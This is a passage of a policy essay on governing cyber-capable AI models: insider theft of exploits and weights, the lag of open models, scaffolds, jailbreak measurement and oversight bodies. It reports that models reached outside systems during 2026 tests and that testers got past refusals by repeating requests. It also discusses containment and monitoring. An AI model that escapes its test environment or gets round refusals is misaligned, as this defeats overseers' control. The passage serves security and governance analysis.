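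The investigation led to the firing of one of Williams's subordinates. Williams continued, and delivered the last tool days before FBI agents interviewed him in July 2025, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He told the agents how a thief might have removed the code, and later admitted that he had used that method himself.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Williams accepted that his employer had lost $35 million. The court later set restitution at $10 million, according to Zero Day.

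The harm the tools did is harder to establish. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury says Operation Zero sold them to at least one unauthorised user. The tools may also be connected to Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* reports claims by two former L3Harris employees that Trenchant built at least part of the kit. Google found a criminal group in China using it in large campaigns but could not tell how the group got it. None of this proves that Williams's sales were the source.

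### Protecting weights and access

Schulte and Williams both had unusually wide access, and both their employers learned of the loss from outsiders. A custodian holding model weights would also need a few administrators with access to them. It could send its logs to another organisation, where those administrators could not delete them. Someone outside the custodian's management should investigate any leak.

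The size of the files gives some protection against theft over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. But a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the custodian would also have to control what staff carry in and out, as Trenchant evidently failed to do.

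Stolen weights could do harm for longer than a single stolen exploit. EternalBlue stopped working on each computer once its owner installed Microsoft's patch. Operation Zero had agreed to pay Williams extra for new versions that got around such patches. Someone with stolen weights could look for new flaws after the old ones were patched, at least until defenders had used an equally good model on the same software.

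An attacker can also use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, people without permission used Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. Stolen access is less serious than stolen weights because the operator can cut it off. However, Anthropic's engineers had asked the model for an exploit and got a working one overnight, so an intruder might need only a few hours of access. A custodian that served small organisations through approved contractors would have to secure each contractor's systems as well as its own.

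The model itself can also cause trouble, even if every user is honest. Several developers' models reached outside systems during tests in 2026, so anyone operating such a model should assume that it may reach systems outside its test environment. The operator should block outgoing connections by default, keep passwords for real systems away from the model, keep the weights out of reach of the model's own tools, and have someone on duty who can stop a run. A custodian's repair service could damage an uninvolved company's network even if the custodian meant well.

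### How far open models trail

Even perfect security would not stop rivals from building comparable models. Open-weight models matter most because anyone can run them unobserved. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

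AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performed about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February. In simulated network attacks, which require sustaining a plan over many steps, it performed more like Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the longer gap in the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

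The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards did little to block the work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them. But none had matched the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether later open models would.

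The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, examined a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July. In the simulation "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 lags behind those models. Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps, so a gap of about five months seems reasonable on this one measure.

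Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. In a test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Exclusive control of a model that writes exploits may therefore last longer than exclusive control of one that only finds flaws.

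A custodian can't extend this period by getting a better model. Suppose Mythos Preview could find a flaw in April that no open model could. Once an open model matches the April version, attackers can use it to find that flaw too, even if the custodian has a much stronger model by then.

### Aisle's reproduction of Mythos findings

Some critics say attackers never had to wait for a model like Mythos Preview. The security company Aisle gave smaller models, including several that anyone can download, the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's Stanislav Fort reported that all eight models tested detected the overflow in FreeBSD, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens.

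However, Aisle had given the models the right function and told them how it fitted into the system, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an operating system. When Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right file and asked them to look for flaws, none correctly identified the FreeBSD flaw. They did no better on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. In Aisle's test, only one model in eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt included a hint about the kind of arithmetic error involved.

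The cheap models also raised false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Aisle showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Three reported a vulnerability every time, and only one was right in all three runs. Fort answers that a good system filters out such mistakes, which he says supports his claim that the surrounding system matters more than the model. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to build the filter. Aisle sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

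Aisle did not ask the models to build a working attack. They could discuss how one might work, and some suggested ways around the limit on message length, but Aisle did not test these suggestions. None of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the attack across several messages. Bruce Schneier, who reportedly advises Aisle, accepts the distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on Schneier on Security. In April he thought this distinction gave defenders an advantage, because an AI could find and fix a flaw more easily than find and exploit it, but he expected the advantage to shrink. Elsewhere he has been less hopeful, saying that flaws are easier to exploit than to fix.

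AISLE's later *System Over Model* answers the complaint about isolated code by describing a tool that searches a whole codebase. The tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, using models as small as the cheapest one in the first test, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In an independent rerun on about 50 files, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that two open-weight models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result. Cheap models can evidently find some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, though not on every attempt, and they haven't been shown to match its exploits.

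### Model, tools and test

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that offensive capability depends on the model, the scaffold around it and how someone tests it, so it is not a fixed property of the model. They conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient.

To separate the model's contribution from its scaffold's, the researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws. They ran a very small open model (1.2 billion weights) on it, inside a system containing three other kinds of tool. These searched the code for suspicious patterns, supplied inputs that the researchers had written to trigger crashes, and detected memory errors as the program ran. The full system found all nine flaws. Without the pattern search and the prepared inputs, the model pointed to two of the nine and could not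 make the program crash on any of them.

The score of nine out of nine means little by itself, because the researchers had improved their system on the same nine flaws over five versions. The gap between the two results is more informative, since tuning the scaffold did not make the model capable on its own. But the experiment used only one tiny model. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether a larger one would have managed without help, as Anthropic claims Mythos Preview can.

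AgentFlow is a system that automatically redesigns the scaffold around a model. On a set of 89 computing tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, two of which let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search took seven days on 192 graphics processors, which puts it within reach of a government or a well-funded gang but not of most criminals.

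Another experiment concerned how jailbreaks are measured. The researchers used five copies of the small model to generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for help with explosives, phishing and hacking. An AI judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful instructions in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. The researcher judged the answers alone and did not record each decision, but three automated graders using a published standard also found far less harm in Claude's answers than the AI judge had, between 1.9% and 11.6%.

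A regulator that relied on the first kind of score might suspend a fairly safe model and needlessly cut off defenders. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with such a dispute, over whether a jailbreak gave users any capability that public models lacked. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that gives a jailbreak zero if a public tool can get an equivalent result with a similar scaffold and no extra expertise.

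A custodian could use the same comparison to decide when to relax its restrictions. It should test the restricted model against the best open model running in the best available scaffold, because attackers can combine the two. If it tested the open model without a scaffold, it might keep a restriction for months after attackers had found a way around it.

Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions delay attackers, but think the delay is shorter than the policy debate assumes. They argue that governments mostly worry about foreign states and organised criminals, who have the skills to build scaffolds. This is a good objection to relying on restrictions against states, but it is weaker when applied to ordinary extortionists, who can do serious damage to a hospital and may have to wait until somebody publishes a scaffold they can use.

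### What a head start buys

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much repair fits into a lead:

*flaws patched during the lead = months of lead × flaws patched per month*

Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws shows that the number patched rose from 97 on 22 May to 629 on 2 November, or about 99 a month. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. The table applies the monthly patching rate to AISI's estimates of the lead, including the longest from 2025. The last column assumes that users take three months to install a patch.

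| Lead | Patches released | Share of the 4,458 outstanding | Patches installed before the lead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 396 | 9% | 99 |
| 7 months | 693 | 16% | 396 |
| 10 months | 990 | 22% | 693 |

At this rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the list, even if nobody added to it. To clear it within seven months, again with no additions, they would have to patch 637 flaws a month. But Anthropic was reporting about 650 new flaws a month, more than six times as many as maintainers were patching.

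The calculation treats all flaws as equal, which makes the lead look less useful than it is. In May, maintainers had not yet patched 455 of the high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. At 99 a month, they could have fixed all of those in under five months if they had worked on nothing else. A lead also gives operators time to disconnect vulnerable equipment or improve their monitoring, which a count of patches leaves out. But the dashboard also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, and an attacker with a similar model may find those first.

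The formula also shows that faster repair can make up for a shorter lead. If maintainers patched 173 flaws a month, they would fix as many in four months as they now fix in seven. Paying for more maintainers may be easier than delaying every rival developer by three months, and the extra patches would still be useful after the lead ended.

### One custodian or several holders

Moving models to a single custodian could reduce the number of sites a thief could steal from. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each keep a comparable model at one site, and each site has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.6%. If the developers gave all five models to one custodian with equally good security and kept no copies, the chance would fall to 2%.

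A thief who broke into the custodian's site would get five models instead of one. But if the models have similar abilities, stealing the first would cause most of the harm, so keeping them together could still be worthwhile. The custodian's site would have to be almost five times as likely to be robbed as a developer's before the chance of any theft returned to 9.6%. That could happen, because a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to target the site, just as it would a central store of escrowed encryption keys.

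This advantage depends on the developers giving up their own copies, which they are unlikely to do. If they kept them and licensed copies to the custodian, six sites would hold copies and the chance of a theft would rise to 11.4%.

The CIA and the NSA both lost files they badly wanted to keep secret, despite having far more money and experience than a new custodian would have. The custodian should therefore plan for a break-in and limit what one intruder or employee could take. It could store each client's findings separately and give reviewers access only to the cases they are working on. Schulte got the entire archive from one administrator session because the CIA's centre had almost none of these restrictions.

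## Oversight and accountability

Separate files and limited logins would protect a custodian from thieves, but not from its own managers. A manager might leave a flaw unreported because it is in a friend's product, or turn away a security firm that competes with a donor. Someone outside the custodian has to be able to discover such decisions and overrule them.

A company already answers to its board, which can dismiss its managers, to its customers, who can leave, and to regulators, who can investigate it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel testimony from executives. Governments already answer to voters, legislators and courts, though courts can be slow. The June suspension of Anthropic's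 models ended a week after a customer sued over it.

A custodian would have no shareholders or voters, and its clients might have no other provider. If it were an American charity, a state attorney general could sue over misused donations but probably wouldn't review a decision to deny a penetration tester access. Any power to correct the custodian would have to come from its charter, contracts or a statute.

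### Independent of whom?

A body that is independent of developers can still do what a minister or donor wants. CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, belongs to no AI company. But the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. Some people think its closer ties to the White House are an advantage because they might bring it more money.

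Much depends on who appoints the leaders, sets the budget, supplies the staff and can dismiss people. The table lists suggested rules for a custodian.

| | To be independent of developers | To be independent of governments | To be independent of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Developers fill a minority of board seats, and nobody who owns their shares decides cases | Several institutions each choose some members | Donors and paying clients get no seats |
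| Budget | A compulsory levy, which a company can't withhold after a bad report | Funding fixed for several years | No single source provides more than a fifth |
| Staffing | The custodian's own employees decide cases, and wait a year before joining a developer | The custodian hires its own staff | Reviewers don't know who gives money |
| Removal | Developers have no vote | Fixed terms, with dismissal only for stated causes | No grant may depend on a dismissal |

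Funding is the hardest part of independent oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the rating agencies and could switch to a more generous one. A compulsory levy removes that option because each company pays regardless of what the tester concludes. The article goes further and proposes spending AI companies' money on shared testing equipment, with none going to the people who define "safe". Neutral money is hard to find, though, because governments attach conditions to grants and rich donors may own shares in AI companies.

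Rules that protect overseers from removal can also fail. Anyone who reviews classified work needs a security clearance, so an agency could remove a reviewer it found inconvenient by revoking her clearance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed dismissal only for specified causes.

Even a custodian with perfect rules would depend on developers for its models. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that outside testers currently get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time. A developer that disliked a custodian's decisions could withhold the next version without interfering with the custodian's board.

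### The proposals of 2026

In June and July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed an oversight body, all within about five weeks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three want outsiders to examine advanced models before public release and the United States to set the terms. In October, about 400 scientists made a fourth proposal.

| Proposal | Powers | Funding | Members | Status in December 2026 |
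|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | Tests models before release, at first only if developers agree; later, models must pass before sale in the US | Mostly from industry | A majority of independent experts, with industry, government and open-source representatives | The White House considered a similar plan in July; nobody appears to have founded the body |
| Dario Amodei's aviation-style regulator | The government can block or reverse a release | Not settled | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | Needs an act of Congress |
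| Sam Altman's international forum | Sets standards, analyses risks and gives rule-abiding countries and companies access to AI | Not settled | Governments, independent experts and others | Still a proposal |
| The scientists' international body | Sets containment standards and keeps a registry of serious incidents | Not settled | Not settled | Still a proposal |

None of these bodies would hold the models. Hassabis's would come closest, since its testers would need access to unreleased models from every leading company, but the developers would still run the models and choose their customers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, this access would make the organization one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

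In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes an oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models to the body up to 30 days before release. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write tests that developers hadn't seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis told The Economist, in *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, that an ordinary government agency "would not be able to move fast enough, or have the right resources", but that a pure industry body would not be suitable either. According to TechCentral, he wanted the new body running before the end of 2026.

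The standards body would cover any model that scored above set thresholds on its tests, whether open or closed and whatever its origin. This would include small but capable models that a limit based on computing power would exclude. However, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to discourage this, which is plausible for a company seeking investors but not for one trying to avoid a review.

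In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory testing for models above a computing-power threshold. The government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. He leaves open whether officials or licensed private firms would do the tests. Competing firms might win business by being lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did, so the government would have to inspect them closely.

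This power to block a release is the main difference from OpenAI's ideas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not stop a model from going on sale. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman also suggested an international forum to world leaders at the G7 summit that month. He described the idea in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, citing aviation rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Countries and companies that broke the forum's rules could lose access to advanced AI, but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement "the open question". Threatening to withhold OpenAI's models might influence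 a country that needs them, but it would not restrain OpenAI itself.

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. A November OpenAI essay, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), said developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for governments and civil society to help write any such standards. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former head of the US communications regulator, noted that similar international bodies in finance worked because breaking their standards carried real penalties.

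The signatories of the October letter, who came from 34 countries, wanted developers to keep advanced models under independent oversight and, at first, cut off from outside networks, without waiting for a new international body. The registry of incidents should eventually be public. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the letter called some of the year's break-ins "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, also blames engineering failures for the recent incidents. If he and the signatories are right, containment standards could prevent many incidents without anyone having to decide how dangerous a model is.

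In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but in September it chose a voluntary agreement. Amodei's plan requires Congress to act. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections. They would need 290 and 67 votes to override a presidential veto, including those of up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports to Congress, might get enough votes.

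A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale might not cover a custodian. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, and a custodian might run a similar model for years without selling it to the public. The rule should instead apply whenever anyone outside the developer starts using a model.

### FINRA and the Alpine case

FINRA is a non-profit company, but almost every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join it. It writes rules for more than 3,000 member firms, inspects their books, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work.

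The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's new rules, can change existing ones and can remove FINRA's officers for cause. A broker who loses before a FINRA hearing panel can appeal to FINRA's own appeals council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this may not be enough, because the outsiders can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

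The SEC's supervision also helps keep FINRA constitutional. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to adopt them. A private body may therefore help the government, but officials must keep control of decisions that bind other people.

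A lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, tested how much control government officials need over FINRA, a private regulator. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion after finding that it had misused customers' money and charged unreasonable fees, including an account fee of $5,000 a month. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which delayed the expulsion. In 2023 FINRA's enforcement staff accused Alpine of ignoring an order to stop and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine then sued. The faster procedure would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC had reviewed it.

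In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win on this point. FINRA could continue its hearing, but could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed. A later reversal would do little to help a brokerage that had already closed. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole was constitutional, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

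Hassabis's body would probably face the same limit once its tests became compulsory. If a model failed, a federal agency might have to confirm the decision before the developer had to keep the model off the market. That delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so the agency would need its own power to order a short suspension. The agency would also need far more staff than CAISI's small budget allows.

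A custodian that acted only under contracts would face less legal risk from the Alpine ruling, since a private organisation can generally choose its clients. The risk would increase if Congress made the custodian's refusals binding on every developer. Anyone it refused would then lose access everywhere because of a private body's decision, and would have a stronger argument that a public official should review the refusal before it took effect.

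### Auditors under the White House accord

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that six companies signed on 29 September, which has four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor independently assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board reviews both sets of reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

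According to CNA, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no agreed minimum standards to test against for the first month. The companies also said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although her company sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The White House accord creates no body to inspect the auditors. Congress created one for financial auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts in 2000 and $27 million for consulting. Congress also banned audit firms from selling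 many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

The accord has no formal enforcement, but if a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception. The accord covers how companies control their models but not how they choose their users, so an auditor could approve all of Anthropic's monitoring without asking whether it had treated a competitor's application for access fairly.

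Even a thorough audit can mislead. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at the US standards institute, says that when officials announce that a model has passed a test, the public takes this to mean it is safe. She adds that developers start training for any test that decides whether they can release a model. Auditing a custodian should be easier than certifying a model, because many of the custodian's duties are measurable. For example, an auditor can check whether it reported a flaw within 14 days without deciding what makes an AI system safe.

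### How judges review secret work

A custodian can't publish a list of unfixed flaws, or the evidence that an applicant works for a foreign spy agency. Secret surveillance raises similar problems, and Britain and the United States both have judges review it.

In Britain, a minister usually signs the warrant that lets a spy agency intercept messages or hack into computers. A judge working under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case the agency can begin at once, but the judge must decide within three working days. The Commissioner's staff inspect the agencies afterwards, and review how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, decides which software flaws to disclose and which to keep secret.

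The Commissioner must be a current or former senior judge. The prime minister appoints the Commissioner for three years, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister, and normally can't dismiss the Commissioner during that time unless both houses of Parliament agree. The Home Office funds the Commissioner, who is therefore less protected against a small budget than against dismissal.

Civil liberties groups complain that the judges only ask whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, and don't make the decision afresh. A more serious weakness came to light in 2019, when the security service MI5 told the Commissioner that it had been mishandling intercepted data. Judges had approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5 had known about serious problems for years before it reported them.

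The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, whom the chief justice picks from other federal courts for terms of up to seven years. It usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Critics have called it a rubber stamp for this, which is a little unfair because the government often changes an application after the court's staff object. In one three-month period in 2013, about 24% of applications involved substantial changes.

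A judge who hears only from the government can object only to what it tells her. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email that the bureau used in preparing one of the applications. A lawyer for Page might have noticed some of these problems, but the court's process excluded them both. Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside experts who can argue against the government in important cases, although the judges decide when to call them.

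A custodian could avoid some of these weaknesses. Its reviewer should be able to search the records directly instead of relying on a summary from the managers. When the custodian refuses an applicant on secret grounds, a lawyer with a security clearance could see the evidence and argue the applicant's side. A foreign applicant would still have to trust a lawyer cleared by another country.

### Duties for a custodian

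The following duties would let outsiders check and correct a custodian. The numbers are suggestions.

| Duty | What the custodian would have to do | Is there a working precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Record every use of a model and every copy of its weights, and send a fingerprint of the log to two outside bodies each hour | Yes, for website certificates |
| Outside audit | Let the oversight body choose an auditor each year | Yes, for company accounts; audits under the AI accord are only starting |
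| Refusal and revocation figures | Publish them every quarter, by country and type of applicant | Yes, in the US pathogen programme |
| Incident reports | Tell the oversight body within 24 hours, and publish a summary later | Yes, for pathogens, explosives and some AI incidents |
| Liability | Carry insurance and pay fixed penalties for security failures | Partly, for nuclear reactors |
| Appeal route | Accept the decision of an outside reviewer, with a court as the last step | Yes, for American stockbrokers |
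| Secret government demands | Obey only written orders, challenge doubtful ones before a judge, and publish how many arrive | Partly, for surveillance requests |
| Expiry date | Stop operating after three years unless renewed | Yes, for American surveillance powers |

A tamper-evident log links its entries together. The computer calculates a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint before it:

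*new fingerprint = H(new entry, previous fingerprint)*

The function *H* produces a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone changes a single character of the input. If an administrator deleted Tuesday's log entry, every later fingerprint would change and no longer match the copies held outside. Schulte could delete the CIA's log files because he controlled the computer that held them. Public logs of website certificates use a related method. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

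A custodian's log can't show activity that nobody recorded. If the custodian uses hosted access, however, the developer also has records, and an auditor can compare them with the log. For a custodian that runs its own copy of a model, the auditor would have to compare the log with the computers' running time instead.

Auditors can check random samples of cases by hand. If the custodian mishandles 1% of its refusals, a sample of 100 refusals has a 63% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Sampling is much worse at finding a single deliberate abuse. If a manager buries one flaw report out of 10,000 to protect a friend's company, a sample of 300 reports has only a 3% chance of including it. Software should therefore send the oversight body a daily list of overdue reports, without details of the flaws, so that a buried report shows up the day after its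 deadline.

The custodian could follow existing rules on incidents. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would also let a government agency coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause, with extensive access to the AI system. The custodian could accept the same terms and send its public summaries to the scientists' registry if one is set up.

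Liability would be hard to establish if criminals shut down a hospital using stolen weights, because the hospital would have to prove which copy of which model they had used. A fixed penalty for losing the weights would avoid that problem. But if a custodian's model breaks into an uninvolved company during a repair, the logs should record what happened, and insurance could pay for the damage. American nuclear operators already have to carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common fund. The law also limits the industry's total liability, which critics consider a hidden subsidy.

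Custodians may need protection from claims for damages over their admissions decisions. American courts generally give FINRA this protection for its regulatory decisions. Without it, a custodian might approve a doubtful applicant just to avoid a lawsuit. Rejected applicants could still appeal, but they couldn't claim damages.

The rule on secret demands matters most to foreign clients. An intelligence agency might order the custodian to hand over details of a flaw in a German router, or to stop helping a particular company, and forbid it to tell anyone. The custodian should insist on a written order that states its legal basis, and take any doubtful order to a judge. The ban on disclosure should end after a year unless a judge renews it. American technology companies already publish the number of national security requests they receive, in broad bands such as 0 to 499. The Foreign Intelligence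 Surveillance Court deals with surveillance, so Congress would probably have to give some court the power to hear these other disputes in secret.

A custodian could also keep the right to close a service. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its users' encrypted data. Apple wasn't allowed to discuss the order, but it publicly withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers. The press had already reported the order, but customers would have noticed from the withdrawal alone that something was wrong.

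An expiry date makes somebody decide whether the custodian is still worth having, since its restrictions will do little good once an open model is equally capable. Congress has put expiry dates on several surveillance powers. One of these, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate couldn't agree on an extension. An expiry date also gives leverage to anyone who can block renewal, including a developer that dislikes the custodian. An independent review published six months before the expiry date would at least make such a developer argue against public evidence.

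The charter would need a plan for closing the custodian down. The custodian would send every unfinished flaw report to the software's maker and return or delete the weights. An outside body would keep the logs for several years so former clients could still find out what the custodian had done with their code.
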